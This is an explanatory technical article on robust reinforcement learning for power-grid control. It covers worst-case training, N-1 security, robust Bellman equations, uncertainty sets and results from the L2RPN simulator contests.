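# Robust reinforcement learning for power grids and other critical infrastructure: where worst-case training has been applied and where it falls short

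## Learned controllers for power grids and what worst-case training means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a reward that measures how good the result was, and an algorithm adjusts the controller to increase the total reward. Robust RL, or worst-case training, trains the controller against the most harmful disturbance in a chosen set, such as all failures of a single power line, rather than under average conditions.

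Electricity grids are an appealing use for learned controllers because decisions come every few minutes and the options run to tens of thousands. But a bad choice can black out a region, so controllers learn in simulators rather than by trial and error on live grids. Most of this research addresses the open question of whether a controller still behaves well in conditions that the simulator did not include.

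### What a grid controller decides

A power grid is a cyber-physical system: a physical process that software controls by reading sensors and sending commands to equipment. Self-driving cars, water networks and heating systems in large buildings are other examples. In a transmission grid, which carries power over long distances at high voltage, the sensors measure power flows and voltages, and the commands go to circuit breakers, transformers and power stations.

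*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains for newcomers the three limits that grid operators have to respect. A line that carries too much current heats up, sags and may discharge to the ground. Voltage has to stay close to its intended level everywhere. Generation has to match consumption at every moment, and operators judge this balance by the frequency of the alternating current (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America). Operators cannot send power from a particular plant to a particular town, because current divides among the lines according to their electrical resistance. When one line disconnects, its share moves to the others, which may overload and disconnect in turn, and large blackouts often grow this way.

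Four control tasks follow from these limits, and they run on very different clocks.

Frequency control is the fastest of these tasks. Under the European Union's 2017 regulation on operating transmission systems, the first reserves in continental Europe must reach full output within 30 seconds of a large imbalance, and frequency should be back in its normal range within 15 minutes. Automatic devices at the power stations handle the early response without human involvement.

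Voltage control is more local. Regulators on generators respond within seconds, while transformer settings and capacitor banks take tens of seconds to minutes. For the highest-voltage lines in continental Europe, the same regulation sets a normal band of 90 to 105 percent of the reference voltage.

Generator dispatch sets how much each plant produces. Markets fix most of this output between a day and an hour ahead, and operators then order corrections, called redispatch, over minutes to hours. Plants can change output only at a limited rate, and their owners want compensation for doing so.

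Topology control changes how the grid is connected. An operator can switch a line in or out, or split a substation. Lines, generators and loads connect to metal busbars inside a substation, and moving some of them to a second busbar turns one junction into two, which changes how power flows across the grid. This kind of control usually works over minutes. In *Power Grid Topology Control*, Han, Xu and Hill (2026) distinguish it from emergency topology control, which acts in the moments after a disturbance, for instance by deliberately cutting a failing grid into islands.

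Kelly and colleagues rank the remedies for an overloaded line from cheapest to most expensive: switching lines, splitting or joining busbars, redispatching generators and, last, cutting off customers. The first two change the network's topology, an option that Han and colleagues describe as heavily underused, although the remote-controlled breakers already exist and can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Topology changes are not entirely free, though. In *RL2Grid*, a set of test tasks designed with grid operators, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a debate about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. The European regulation also requires operators to weigh the risk that a topology change itself causes a short circuit.

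### The N-1 rule and the arithmetic of switching

Lightning, wind and equipment failure take lines out of service without warning. Operators therefore run the grid to survive the loss of any one component. This is called the N-1 rule, and N-k extends it to the loss of any k components at once.

Calling a learned controller "N-1 secure" can suggest more than the legal rule requires. Under the European regulation, each operator keeps a list of contingencies that must cover the loss of single elements and certain multiple losses with a common cause. Coincidental failures are classed separately and need not be listed. After a listed loss, a line may exceed its normal limit for a short time if the operator has a remedy ready. The rule also doesn't apply during switching sequences, so a controller that switches often is exempt more of the time.

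European operators must simulate the listed contingencies at least every 15 minutes. In North America, standard TOP-001-3 from NERC, the continent's grid reliability body, required a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. Checking the current grid is manageable because it takes roughly one power-flow calculation for each possible loss, but the number of calculations becomes unmanageable when searching for a better arrangement.

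A substation with two busbars and N connected elements has up to 2^N arrangements, as *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Many are useless. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing, and a generator on a busbar with no line attached is cut off. For L lines, G generators and D loads, Marchesini and colleagues give the usable number as

2^(L+G+D−1) − 2^(G+D) − 1.

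With four lines, two generators and one load, this comes to 64 − 8 − 1 = 55. A single large substation can have more than 65,000.

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes the direct way to check N-1 security, which is to simulate each candidate switching action together with the loss of each line. One widely used test grid has 36 substations, 59 lines and about 65,000 switching actions, so trying every pair would take about 3.8 million power-flow calculations for a single decision. If the decision is due in five minutes, that is nearly 13,000 calculations a second. These figures cover only single actions, not sequences of them.

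Engineers have optimisation methods that avoid listing every option. But van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, find that many of the methods that can split busbars have at least one of four limitations: they are slow, handle only a few substations, rely on a simplified model that ignores voltage, or solve for a single moment even though switching now affects what is possible an hour later. In practice, according to Kelly and colleagues, operators rely on experience instead.

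A learned controller may need years of simulated operation to train, but once trained, it can propose an action almost at once. The proposal may still be wrong, but checking it against 59 line losses takes little computation. This is a reasonable case for using learned controllers as advisers, but a weaker one for letting them act alone.

### One grid task as a Markov decision process

Suppose it is early evening on the 36-substation grid and one line carries 104 percent of its thermal limit. Every five minutes, the controller can operate a switch, change a generator's output or wait. RL researchers model this kind of task as a Markov decision process, which has four main parts.

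The state, s, describes the grid's current flows, generation and demand, which busbar each element is connected to, and which equipment is temporarily locked after a recent operation. The actions, a, are the available switching and generation orders. The transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Physics determines how the flows rearrange after a switch, so the randomness comes from demand, weather and equipment failure. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. For this to hold, the state must include any relevant history, such as how long a line has been overloaded.

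The fourth part is the reward, r, a number that the controller collects at each step. Marchesini and colleagues build theirs from three terms,

R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost,

which pay for keeping the grid running, for spare capacity on the lines and for avoiding expensive generator changes. Designers choose the weights α, β and η. No law of physics supplies them.

A policy, π, is the rule that maps states to actions, and today it is usually a neural network. Its quality is its expected return:

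V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from state s and following π.

The discount factor γ, normally just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward one hour ahead keeps about 89 percent of its weight and one a day ahead keeps under 6 percent. On our evening grid, training with that discount would give a good deal of weight to clearing the overload before the 7 p.m. peak and very little to conditions the next morning.

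The E stands for an average over possible futures, weighted by their probability, so ordinary RL gives little weight to rare failures, even severe ones. If a blackout reduces the return by 1,000 points but happens once in 10,000 episodes, it lowers the expected return by only a tenth of a point, and preventing it barely improves the objective used in training.

Most topology studies use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. RTE also launched the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions, which have used Grid2Op and its predecessor. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) describe the simulator in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. Grid2Op feeds in realistic series of demand and generation, passes each of the controller's actions to a conventional power-flow program, and returns the grid's state five minutes later, so a week is 2,016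 steps. Lines that stay overloaded too long disconnect automatically, which can start a cascade, and the episode ends once some customers lose supply. The controller can also simulate an action before committing to it, much as a human operator would.

Some of Grid2Op's simplifications affect what a good score shows. By default, the controller can change one substation and one line per step. In the competition setting, the simulator handles voltage and balances generation with demand, so a good score there is evidence about overloads but provides little evidence about voltage or frequency. Van der Sar and colleagues observe that the basic rules also correspond to N-0 operation, which does not anticipate failures. Experimenters introduce line outages by adding scheduled maintenance or an "opponent" program that disconnects lines.

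### What a disturbance can corrupt

Suppose the policy responds to the overloaded line by splitting a substation. This plan can fail at different points, and which one matters when evaluating any method described as robust.

A line elsewhere may trip, which changes the physical system and therefore its transition probabilities. The measurements are still correct, so the policy at least receives accurate information about the damage at the next step. This category also includes permanent mismatches between the simulator and the real grid, such as slightly wrong line resistances in the simulator.

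A faulty meter could also report 80 percent for the line that is really carrying 104 percent. The grid itself hasn't changed, but the policy receives a false state and picks an action that may be wrong for the real grid. If the error persists, later observations won't correct it.

A breaker can also jam. In that case, the policy had the right information and chose the right action, but the equipment did not carry it out. If the measurements are sound, the failure shows up in them five minutes later.

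Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) formalise the same division in *Robust Gymnasium*, a test suite for robust RL. The observed state s̃ can differ from the true state s, the executed action ã from the chosen action a, and the actual transition probabilities P from the expected P⁰. They also allow false rewards, which do harm while the policy is still learning. Each disturbance may be random, like sensor noise, or adversarial, chosen by an opponent to do damage. They argue that much of the existing work defends against only one type. The N-1 rule has the same gap because it covers losses of physical equipment but not false measurements, so a policy trained only on line losses has had no practice with false meter readings.

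### Robust RL, safe RL and robust control

Robust RL replaces the average over futures with a guard against the worst case. Its objective is

max over π of the min over P in U of E_P[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where U, the uncertainty set, contains every version of the grid that the designer wants to guard against. For N-1 it would hold the intact grid and one copy for each missing component. Theorists call this model a robust Markov decision process. In practice most researchers approximate the inner minimum with an adversary, a second program that looks for harmful disturbances while the policy learns, and they call the procedure adversarial training. It only makes sense with a bounded set, because an adversary that may disconnect everything always wins.

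The worst-case objective is still defined in terms of reward. Suppose an hour of evening grid operation earns 100 points if all customers have power, and the uncertainty set contains one case where nothing happens and one where a particular line trips. One policy redispatches a generator in advance and loses 30 points for doing so. The other waits. If the line trips, this second policy lets a neighbouring line overload for ten minutes before relieving it by switching, and the reward function deducts 20 points.

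| Policy | Return, no trip | Return, line trips | Worst case | Peak loading of neighbouring line after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatch in advance | 70 | 70 | 70 | 97% |
| Wait, then switch | 100 | 80 | 80 | 108% |

Perfect worst-case training selects the waiting policy, because its worst-case reward is 80 rather than 70. If 100 percent is a hard limit, that policy breaks it. Raising the deduction to 40 points reverses the choice, but the choice then depends on someone having picked a large enough deduction. This problem is harder to spot in real reward functions. The overload term in RL2Grid adds up the spare capacity of all lines, so slack on many lines can offset an overload on one.

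Safe RL trains a policy to maximise return subject to explicit constraints that are separate from the reward. Here the constraint is that no line exceeds 100 percent. Redispatching in advance is then the only acceptable choice, provided the constraint covers the case in which the line trips. The waiting policy would satisfy a constraint that covered only the intact grid.

The type of constraint also matters. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes constraints that must hold at every instant from cumulative ones, which cap a total or an average over time. Most grid limits are instantaneous, but cumulative constraints are easier to train with. A rule that overloads may occupy at most 1 percent of a week permits 20 five-minute steps. These might do no harm if spread over the week, but 20 in a row last 100 minutes,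 long enough for the line to disconnect. Su and colleagues find that the main difficulty is constraining the system's next state. Keeping a command within a generator's range is simple, but ensuring that the resulting flows and voltages are acceptable requires a good model of a nonlinear system. They also classify robust RL as one technique within safe RL, so a study's label is a poor guide to what its policy guarantees.

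In classical robust control, which is older than both, an engineer writes down equations for the system, bounds how wrong they may be, and derives a controller that provably behaves acceptably for every system within those bounds. Acceptable behavior usually means stability, in the sense that bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations. This approach suits frequency and voltage, which vary continuously. It fits topology control less well, because each switching action makes the system jump from one set of equations to another. Stability also doesn't guarantee that lines stay within their thermal limits, since a grid can settle into a steady state in which one line is too hot.

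In *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to how control theory and robust RL define robustness. The first requires the output to stay bounded and the second requires the reward to stay high, but an engineer usually has a written requirement that may match neither. Their example is a cart that balances a pole. The controller keeps the pole upright when each push has a force of 10 newtons, but when the same command delivers 20, the pole swings past its permitted angle and falls. They propose measuring a controller's robustness by the range of deviations, in forces, masses or sensor errors, over which it still meets the stated requirement.

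## What the theory of worst-case policies proves, and what the guarantee costs

Worst-case training began as an answer to a statistical problem. The transition probabilities in a Markov decision process usually come from historical records, and a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong probabilities may do badly under the right ones. Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005) warns that optimal policies may be very sensitive to such errors. That paper and Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005) independently proposed applying the max-min objective to a set of possible probabilities instead of relying on a single estimate.

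### One dispatch decision with an uncertain trip rate

Suppose an operator is setting generator output for the next hour while one line is at risk. A cheap dispatch costs 100 if the line stays in service and 1,000 if it trips. A secure dispatch keeps spare capacity running and costs 120, or 150 if the line trips. With p as the probability of a trip, the expected costs are

cheap: 100(1 − p) + 1,000p = 100 + 900p

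secure: 120(1 − p) + 150p = 120 + 30p.

At p = 1 percent these come to 109 and 120.3, so the cheap dispatch is better. If the operator knows only that p may be as high as 5 percent, the worst cases are 145 and 121.5, so the robust choice is the secure dispatch. The secure dispatch becomes better once p exceeds 20/870, or about 2.3 percent.

If the trip rate is 1 percent, the secure dispatch costs the operator an extra 11.3 every hour, about 10 percent of the bill, to guard against a higher rate that doesn't exist. If the rate is 5 percent, the secure dispatch saves 23.5. It is therefore cheaper on average only if there is at least a one-in-three chance that the higher rate is the true one. The max-min rule ignores that probability and picks the secure dispatch even when the operator thinks 5 percent is very unlikely. A defender of the rule would reply that operators often have no sound basis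 for estimating the probability.

Everything now depends on the size of the set. Iyengar sizes it from data, using relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p‖p̂) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′) / p̂(s′) ).

Here p̂ is the estimate from n observations, and the set contains every p for which D is below a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For a single line that either trips or doesn't, the limit at 95 percent confidence is 3.84/(2n). One trip in 100 observed hours gives an estimate of 1 percent and a set that reaches about 3.5 percent, so the robust choice is the secure dispatch. Ten trips in 1,000 hours give the same estimate, but the set reaches only 1.7 percent, so the robust choice is the cheaper dispatch. More data can therefore remove the extra expense of the secure dispatch. But lines seldom trip, and the formula is a large-sample approximation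 that is hardly justified when only one trip has been recorded.

If the true probabilities lie in the set, the policy does at least as well as its worst case over the set, so the guarantee holds with at least the probability that the set contains them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) builds sets for which this probability is 1 − β, where the designer chooses β. The confidence has to apply to the whole model, however. With 1,000 separately estimated probabilities, each with its own 95 percent set, about 50 of the sets will miss the true value. A designer who wants 95 percent confidence in all of them at once has to widen every set, which makes the policy more cautious everywhere.

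### The robust Bellman equation

The cost of 1,000 in the example stands for everything that follows a trip. In a sequence of decisions that figure depends on how well the controller responds afterwards, so an algorithm has to compute it rather than take it as given. Returning to rewards, let V(s) be the highest return that a controller starting in state s can be sure of under the worst probabilities. Iyengar proves that

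V(s) = max over a of the min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

In the robust Bellman equation, an imaginary adversary responds to each action a in state s by choosing, from the set U(s, a), the transition probabilities that give the lowest total of immediate reward and discounted future value. The controller then takes the action whose lowest total is highest. The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the adversary.

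Because V appears on both sides, the equation is solved by repeated approximation, a method called value iteration. It starts with any table of values, such as all zeros, computes the right-hand side for every state, and uses the results as the next table. Suppose two tables differ by at most 10 points in any state. Under any fixed set of probabilities, the average values of the next states also differ by at most 10 points, and discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces this to 9.9. Taking a minimum over probabilities and a maximum over actions can't widen the gap. A pass leaves the true solution unchanged, so each pass multiplies the table's largest error by at most γ, and about 690 passes reduce the initial error to a thousandth. Ordinary value iteration converges at the same rate.

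The extra work is the inner minimum. For the single line it is trivial, because the worst case is simply the highest trip probability allowed. For a relative-entropy set, the worst distribution is proportional to

p̂(s′) · exp( −v(s′)/λ ), where v(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).

This raises the probability of bad outcomes and lowers that of good ones, and a one-dimensional search finds the right λ.

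*Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) concluded that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". But Iyengar, using a related type of uncertainty set, found that robust value iteration took nearly twice as long as ordinary value iteration with 500 states and nearly five times as long with 2,000, although Iyengar calls these results preliminary and the code unoptimised. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) still describes this computation as potentially prohibitive in practice.

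Iyengar also compared robust and ordinary policies on small, randomly generated problems in which the controller decides at each step whether to stop and collect a reward. At 95 percent confidence, the robust policy gave up about 15 percent of nominal performance, and its worst-case return was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. The two policies differed in only a few states, which may explain how the robust policy gained so much protection while giving up so little performance. These results do not predict how much performance a robust policy would give up on a real grid.

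### Rectangularity, and a storm that can strike only once

The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary pick the worst probabilities separately in each state, so its choice in one state doesn't limit its choice in another. Theorists call this assumption rectangularity because the full uncertainty set is then a product of smaller sets, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

Weather doesn't work like that. Suppose power crosses corridor A in the first hour and corridor B in the second, and each normally has a 1 percent chance of tripping. A storm can raise this to 5 percent in one corridor but not in both. The true worst chance of at least one trip is

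1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95 percent.

A rectangular set has no way to express "one or the other", so it also includes the case in which both corridors are weak:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75 percent.

The guarantee is still valid, since the larger set contains every case that can happen, but it is needlessly pessimistic. If losing either corridor costs 900 in total, the worst-case expected loss calculated from the rectangular set is 87.75, although the true expected loss can be no more than 53.55. An operator relying on the rectangular figure would pay 70 for a precaution worth at most 53.55.

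Putting the restriction back into the uncertainty set would not fix this. Value iteration updates one state at a time, so the restriction has no effect and the procedure still converges to 9.75 percent.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) show that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. The proof uses the old puzzle of deciding whether a map of towns and one-way roads allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the adversary chooses the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads into a town must add up to one, like those of the roads out. Only the home town gives a reward, so the adversary tries to delay the traveller's return. With n towns, the average return time can't exceed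 n steps. This limits how low the discounted reward can fall, and it reaches that limit only if every return takes exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all the towns. A program that could always find the exact worst case would therefore also solve the puzzle. The difficulty comes from the rule about incoming roads, which makes the adversary's choices in different towns depend on each other.

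*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that such ties are common in practice. Some are manageable. In one useful kind of uncertainty set, which researchers call "lightning does not strike twice", the adversary may depart from the expected probabilities at most k times, and the state includes a counter of these departures. In the corridor example k is 1, so a storm that has already weakened corridor A cannot also weaken B, and value iteration gives the correct 5.95 percent. The method requires k + 1 copies of every state, which is a modest increase. Engineers already think about N-k security in a similar way, as a budget of k failures.

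Grand-Clément points out, however, that the controller has to know how much of the budget the adversary has used, and it normally observes only whether a line tripped, not how likely it was to trip. A weather service can warn of a storm that makes trips more likely, but nobody reports that a protection relay, the device that disconnects a faulty line, has become unreliable.

Another approach lets a few shared factors, such as regional weather patterns, drive the probabilities in all states. Finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard in general here too, even with a single factor. It becomes tractable when the reward depends only on the current state and action and each factor varies independently of the others. But Grand-Clément shows that the worst case is then identical to that of the larger rectangular set, so the more realistic model is just as pessimistic.

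Iyengar points out that rectangularity also lets the adversary choose new probabilities every time the controller returns to the same state. That is the wrong model for a line with a fixed but unknown weakness, and Iyengar considers it especially troublesome in problems with no fixed end. However, Iyengar proves that for a policy that always treats a given state the same way, the worst case is the same whether or not the probabilities can change.

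It does matter for a policy with memory. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the controller doesn't know which is which. Without memory, it can do no better than choose at random, which collects half the available reward, but with memory it can try one action, see the result and choose correctly from then on. Grand-Clément credits Wiesemann and colleagues with proving, in the 2013 journal version of their paper, that the best robust policy may need this kind of memory. A grid policy that responds only to the current state gives up this advantage.

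### Worst-case training as a two-player game

The max-min objective also describes a game in which whatever the controller gains, the adversary loses. Its solution depends on what the adversary knows when it moves. Suppose the controller must send power through one of the two corridors and the storm will weaken one of them. If the adversary sees the choice first, the chance of a trip is 5 percent either way. If the adversary must commit first, the controller can toss a coin and reduce the chance to 3 percent, the average of 5 and 1. This is why robust policies sometimes have to randomise. Grand-Clément remarks that a randomised medical treatment would be hard to explain to practitioners, and a randomised grid policy might also be hard to explain to control-room operators.

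For rectangular sets that are also closed and convex (any mixture of two members is itself a member), Grand-Clément proves that the controller's best worst-case return is the same whichever side commits first, as long as the controller may randomise. Some policy and adversary therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can improve by changing alone. The policy's return against any other adversary in the set is at least as high as its return against this one.

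The neural-network version takes its usual name from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto et al., 2017). Both players are typically networks, and training alternates between them. The equilibrium guarantee applies only if this training reaches an equilibrium, and the corridor game shows how it can fail to. If the controller favours corridor A, the adversary learns to weaken A. The controller then moves to B, the adversary follows, and the cycle can continue indefinitely without either player settling on the coin toss. A policy saved at any point in this cycle is vulnerable to the adversary's next move, even though it does well against the last one.

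### False observations

So far the adversary has changed the physical system. Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider false measurements instead in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In this formulation the true state s follows the normal probabilities, but the policy receives a false state s̃ from a set B(s) of readings close to the truth:

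max over π of the min over s̃ₜ in B(sₜ) of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, π(s̃ₜ)) ].

Suppose a line's meter may be wrong by up to 5 percentage points. When it reads 98 percent of the thermal limit, the true loading could be anywhere from 93 to 103 percent. A policy that must never miss an overload has to act at any reading above 95 percent. If the meter is in fact accurate, the policy will intervene unnecessarily whenever the loading is between 95 and 100 percent, as if the line had a lower rating.

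For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful readings is an ordinary Markov decision process with the adversary as the decision-maker, so value iteration can solve it. Finding the best policy is harder because the controller has to take the same action at a reading of 98 percent whether the true loading is 93 or 103 percent. It therefore can't optimise each true state separately, and the robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

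The guarantee covers any combination of errors an attacker chooses, as long as the error at each step stays within B(s). It doesn't cover a meter that is wrong by 6 points or a line that trips.

### Sets measured by Wasserstein distance

An uncertainty set defined by relative entropy excludes any failure that never occurred in the data or the simulator, no matter how large the set is, which is a serious limitation for infrastructure. Every distribution in the set multiplies each estimated probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero.

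Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring the work needed to turn one distribution into another. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. Suppose the simulator predicts with certainty that a line will be at 90 percent of its limit in five minutes. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 1 percentage point lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability by 10 points, since 0.1 × 10 = 1. The policy then has to allow for a 10 percent chance that the line reaches its limit, although the simulator gave that outcome no chance. A load of 110 percent is twice as far from the prediction, so the adversary can give it at most a 5 percent chance.

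Grand-Clément shows that existing algorithms can handle such sets. In a distributionally robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are redrawn at each step from an uncertain distribution. If that uncertainty is rectangular, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust Markov decision process over the average probabilities, and the same iteration solves it.

The designer still has to define how far apart two states are. Percentage points are a natural choice for line loadings, but the distance between a grid with a tripped line and an intact one is much less clear, and data can't determine it. If that distance is too large, the set leaves out the failure that matters most, and if it is too small, the policy treats the grid as if it were always about to lose a line. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified distance among the choices that determine whether these methods succeed.

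### How much extra data robustness needs

A robust policy has to perform well under many models, so it might seem to need more training data than an ordinary one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, find that this depends on how the designer measures the set. They assume a simulator that can produce samples for any state and action, and ask how many samples it takes to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible. For S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic terms, ordinary RL needs

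SA / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² ).

For sets based on total variation, which limits the share of probability that the adversary can move to some level σ, robust RL needs

SA / ( (1 − γ)² ε² ) × min{ 1/(1 − γ), 1/σ }.

This requirement never exceeds that of ordinary RL, and with γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it is ten times smaller. For sets based on the chi-squared divergence, which measures changes relative to the original probability, the requirement at σ near 1 rises to SA / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² ), which is a hundred times that of ordinary RL when γ = 0.99. For other values of σ, the number of samples that Shi and colleagues prove sufficient is larger than the number they prove necessary.

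The difference comes from how the two measures treat rare failures. Suppose an outage has an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000. Under total variation with σ = 0.04, its worst-case probability is 4.01 percent. If the true figure is 4 in 10,000, the worst case is 4.04 percent, so the error hardly matters. Under chi-squared with σ = 1, the two worst cases are about 1 and 2 percent. Choosing the right policy may then depend on telling 1 in 10,000 from 4 in 10,000, which takes tens of thousands of samples. This is a problem for grids, because rare failures are the reason for wanting robustness.

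These results improve substantially on the best previous limit, from *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) by Panaganti and Kalathil, which grew with the square of the number of states. But no one can use either formula to plan a training run. On the 36-substation test grid, the 59 lines can be in or out of service in 2^59 ways, which gives nearly 6 × 10^17 states before counting any demand or generation. The formulas also take σ as given. Samples from a simulator can make the policy robust to a chosen σ, but they can't be used to measure how far the simulator is from the real grid.

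### Why the theorems do not cover neural networks

With that many states, nobody can store a table of values, so grid studies use neural networks to approximate the policy, the values or both. The theorems then no longer apply, and more computing power only partly solves this problem.

The convergence proof needs an exact update in every state. When a network is trained on a sample of states, each update also changes its values in other states, including ones it has never encountered, so the argument that each pass reduces the error no longer holds. Even if every value is within ε of the truth, Grand-Clément's bound is that the resulting policy can fall short of the best worst-case return by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of one point in the values allows a shortfall of up to 198 points in the return. The bound also depends on the largest error over all states, which no one can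 measure on a grid with 10^17 states. Some voltage and frequency controllers avoid this problem by building a stability proof into their structure, though stability is a narrower property than return.

The adversary is an approximation too. The theory requires the true minimum over the uncertainty set, but a trained adversary finds only the worst disturbance its search reaches. If it brings the policy's return down to 80, the true worst case is 80 or lower. A test with a weak adversary therefore makes a policy look more robust than it is. Exhaustive search doesn't help much either. There are 32,509 ways to lose three of 59 lines, and if each loss can happen at any of the 12 steps in an hour, there are about 56 million cases for a single starting condition. In *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that adversarial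 training takes substantial computing resources and that even well-defended networks may fail under more sophisticated attacks.

Even a perfect solution protects only against disturbances in the set, which in the dispatch example covers trip rates up to 5 percent. If the line really trips 8 percent of the time, the secure dispatch costs 122.4, slightly more than the guaranteed 121.5, but it is still the right choice because the cheap one costs 172. The secure dispatch can be the wrong choice when the set leaves out a failure of the backup. Suppose the spare capacity is at a gas plant, and the cold spell that brings down the line also freezes the plant's fuel supply. A trip then costs 1,000 under either dispatch. At a 5 percent trip rate, the secure dispatch costs 164 and the cheap one 145, so the operator has paid for protection and ended up worse off.

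## Simulator trials on transmission grids that lose lines

In Grid2Op trials with line outages, the opponent program sets which lines can fail, how often and for how long, and so defines the uncertainty set. The organisers of the L2RPN contests wrote the best-known versions, and their choices explain much of the results.

### The opponent in the L2RPN contests

The robustness track of the 2020 contest used the 36-substation grid with 59 lines. The organisers, Marot and colleagues, tested every entry on 24 weeks, two from each month. A controller scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching a controller that never acts, 80 for finishing the week, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs.

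*Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes how the opponent took lines out of service during each week. Once in every 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnected one of ten lines for four hours. The chance of picking a line was proportional to its current loading divided by its average loading. A line at 90 percent of its limit that usually runs at 60 percent was therefore twice as likely to be disconnected as a line at 60 percent that usually runs at 80 percent. This rule aimed the outages at dangerous moments but still spread them across all ten lines.

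Omnes and colleagues limited the opponent because, they argue, letting it disconnect a line at every step would make the task unrealistic and probably impossible. They chose lines that were already taken out of service at times for scheduled maintenance, so that controllers would have operated without them before. They also considered training an opponent to find the most harmful outages, but that would have required a varied set of reliable controllers to train it against.

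A year later, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, made the opponent harder to predict. Outages still came about once a day, but at irregular intervals, and lasted two to eight hours. The opponent still cut one line at a time, from the same ten. The organisers worried that a more aggressive opponent would make the contest an unrealistic game and discourage people from entering. Attracting entrants is a sensible aim for a contest, but it doesn't help determine which failures a real grid should withstand.

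The 24 test weeks of 2020 contained at most 168 of these outages. Simulating the loss of each of the 59 lines at every five-minute step of those weeks would require about 2.9 million cases. Even a controller that finished every week would therefore have survived only a small sample of the cases the N-1 rule covers, and that sample would have included no outages of 49 of the lines.

No entry came close to finishing every week. The winning controller, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, averaged 59.26, and the runner-up, from Huawei, averaged 46.89. Nine of the 24 weeks went unfinished, nearly all of them in winter, when demand was higher. All of the top ten entries simulated candidate actions before choosing one, which works like a simple shield, so their scores measure the policy and simulator together. One of the top five entries used no learning.

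### Scores with and without line cuts

Omnes and colleagues ran four strong entries and two simple baselines under the rules of two 2020 contests. The main difference between the contests was that only the later one had an opponent.

| Controller | Trained for the contest with an opponent? | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (winner) | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
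| State Grid of China | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| Top entry from the earlier contest | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Baseline that only reconnects lines | No training | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Baseline that never acts | No training | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The entry from the earlier contest lost two thirds of its score when lines began to fail, while Baidu's lost about a seventh. This is consistent with training against outages being helpful. But only one of the strong controllers lacked that training, and it came from a different contest and used different methods, so the comparison can't isolate the training's effect. Omnes and colleagues acknowledge that one such controller is too few for a firm conclusion.

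The State Grid controller scored highest on the undisturbed grid, so anyone choosing a controller by that score would have picked it. But it lost nearly 29 points when the opponent was active, even though its developers had prepared it for the opponent.

A controller can get through an outage by arranging the grid beforehand so that the loss overloads nothing, or by repairing the damage afterwards. To find out which controllers prepared, Omnes and colleagues switched the opponent off and, at every step, simulated the loss of each of the ten lines before the controller could respond. Each simulated loss earned 1 if no line overloaded and 0 if any did. They then ranked the n results from worst to best and gave the result in position j the weight

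w_j = exp( −λ(j − 1)/(n − 1) ).

With the chosen λ, the worst fifth of the outages carries 95 percent of the total weight. With ten lines, a controller gets at most 5 percent of the maximum score if any two of the outages cause an overload, even if the other eight are harmless. This is close to a worst-case measure, but the milder outages still count a little.

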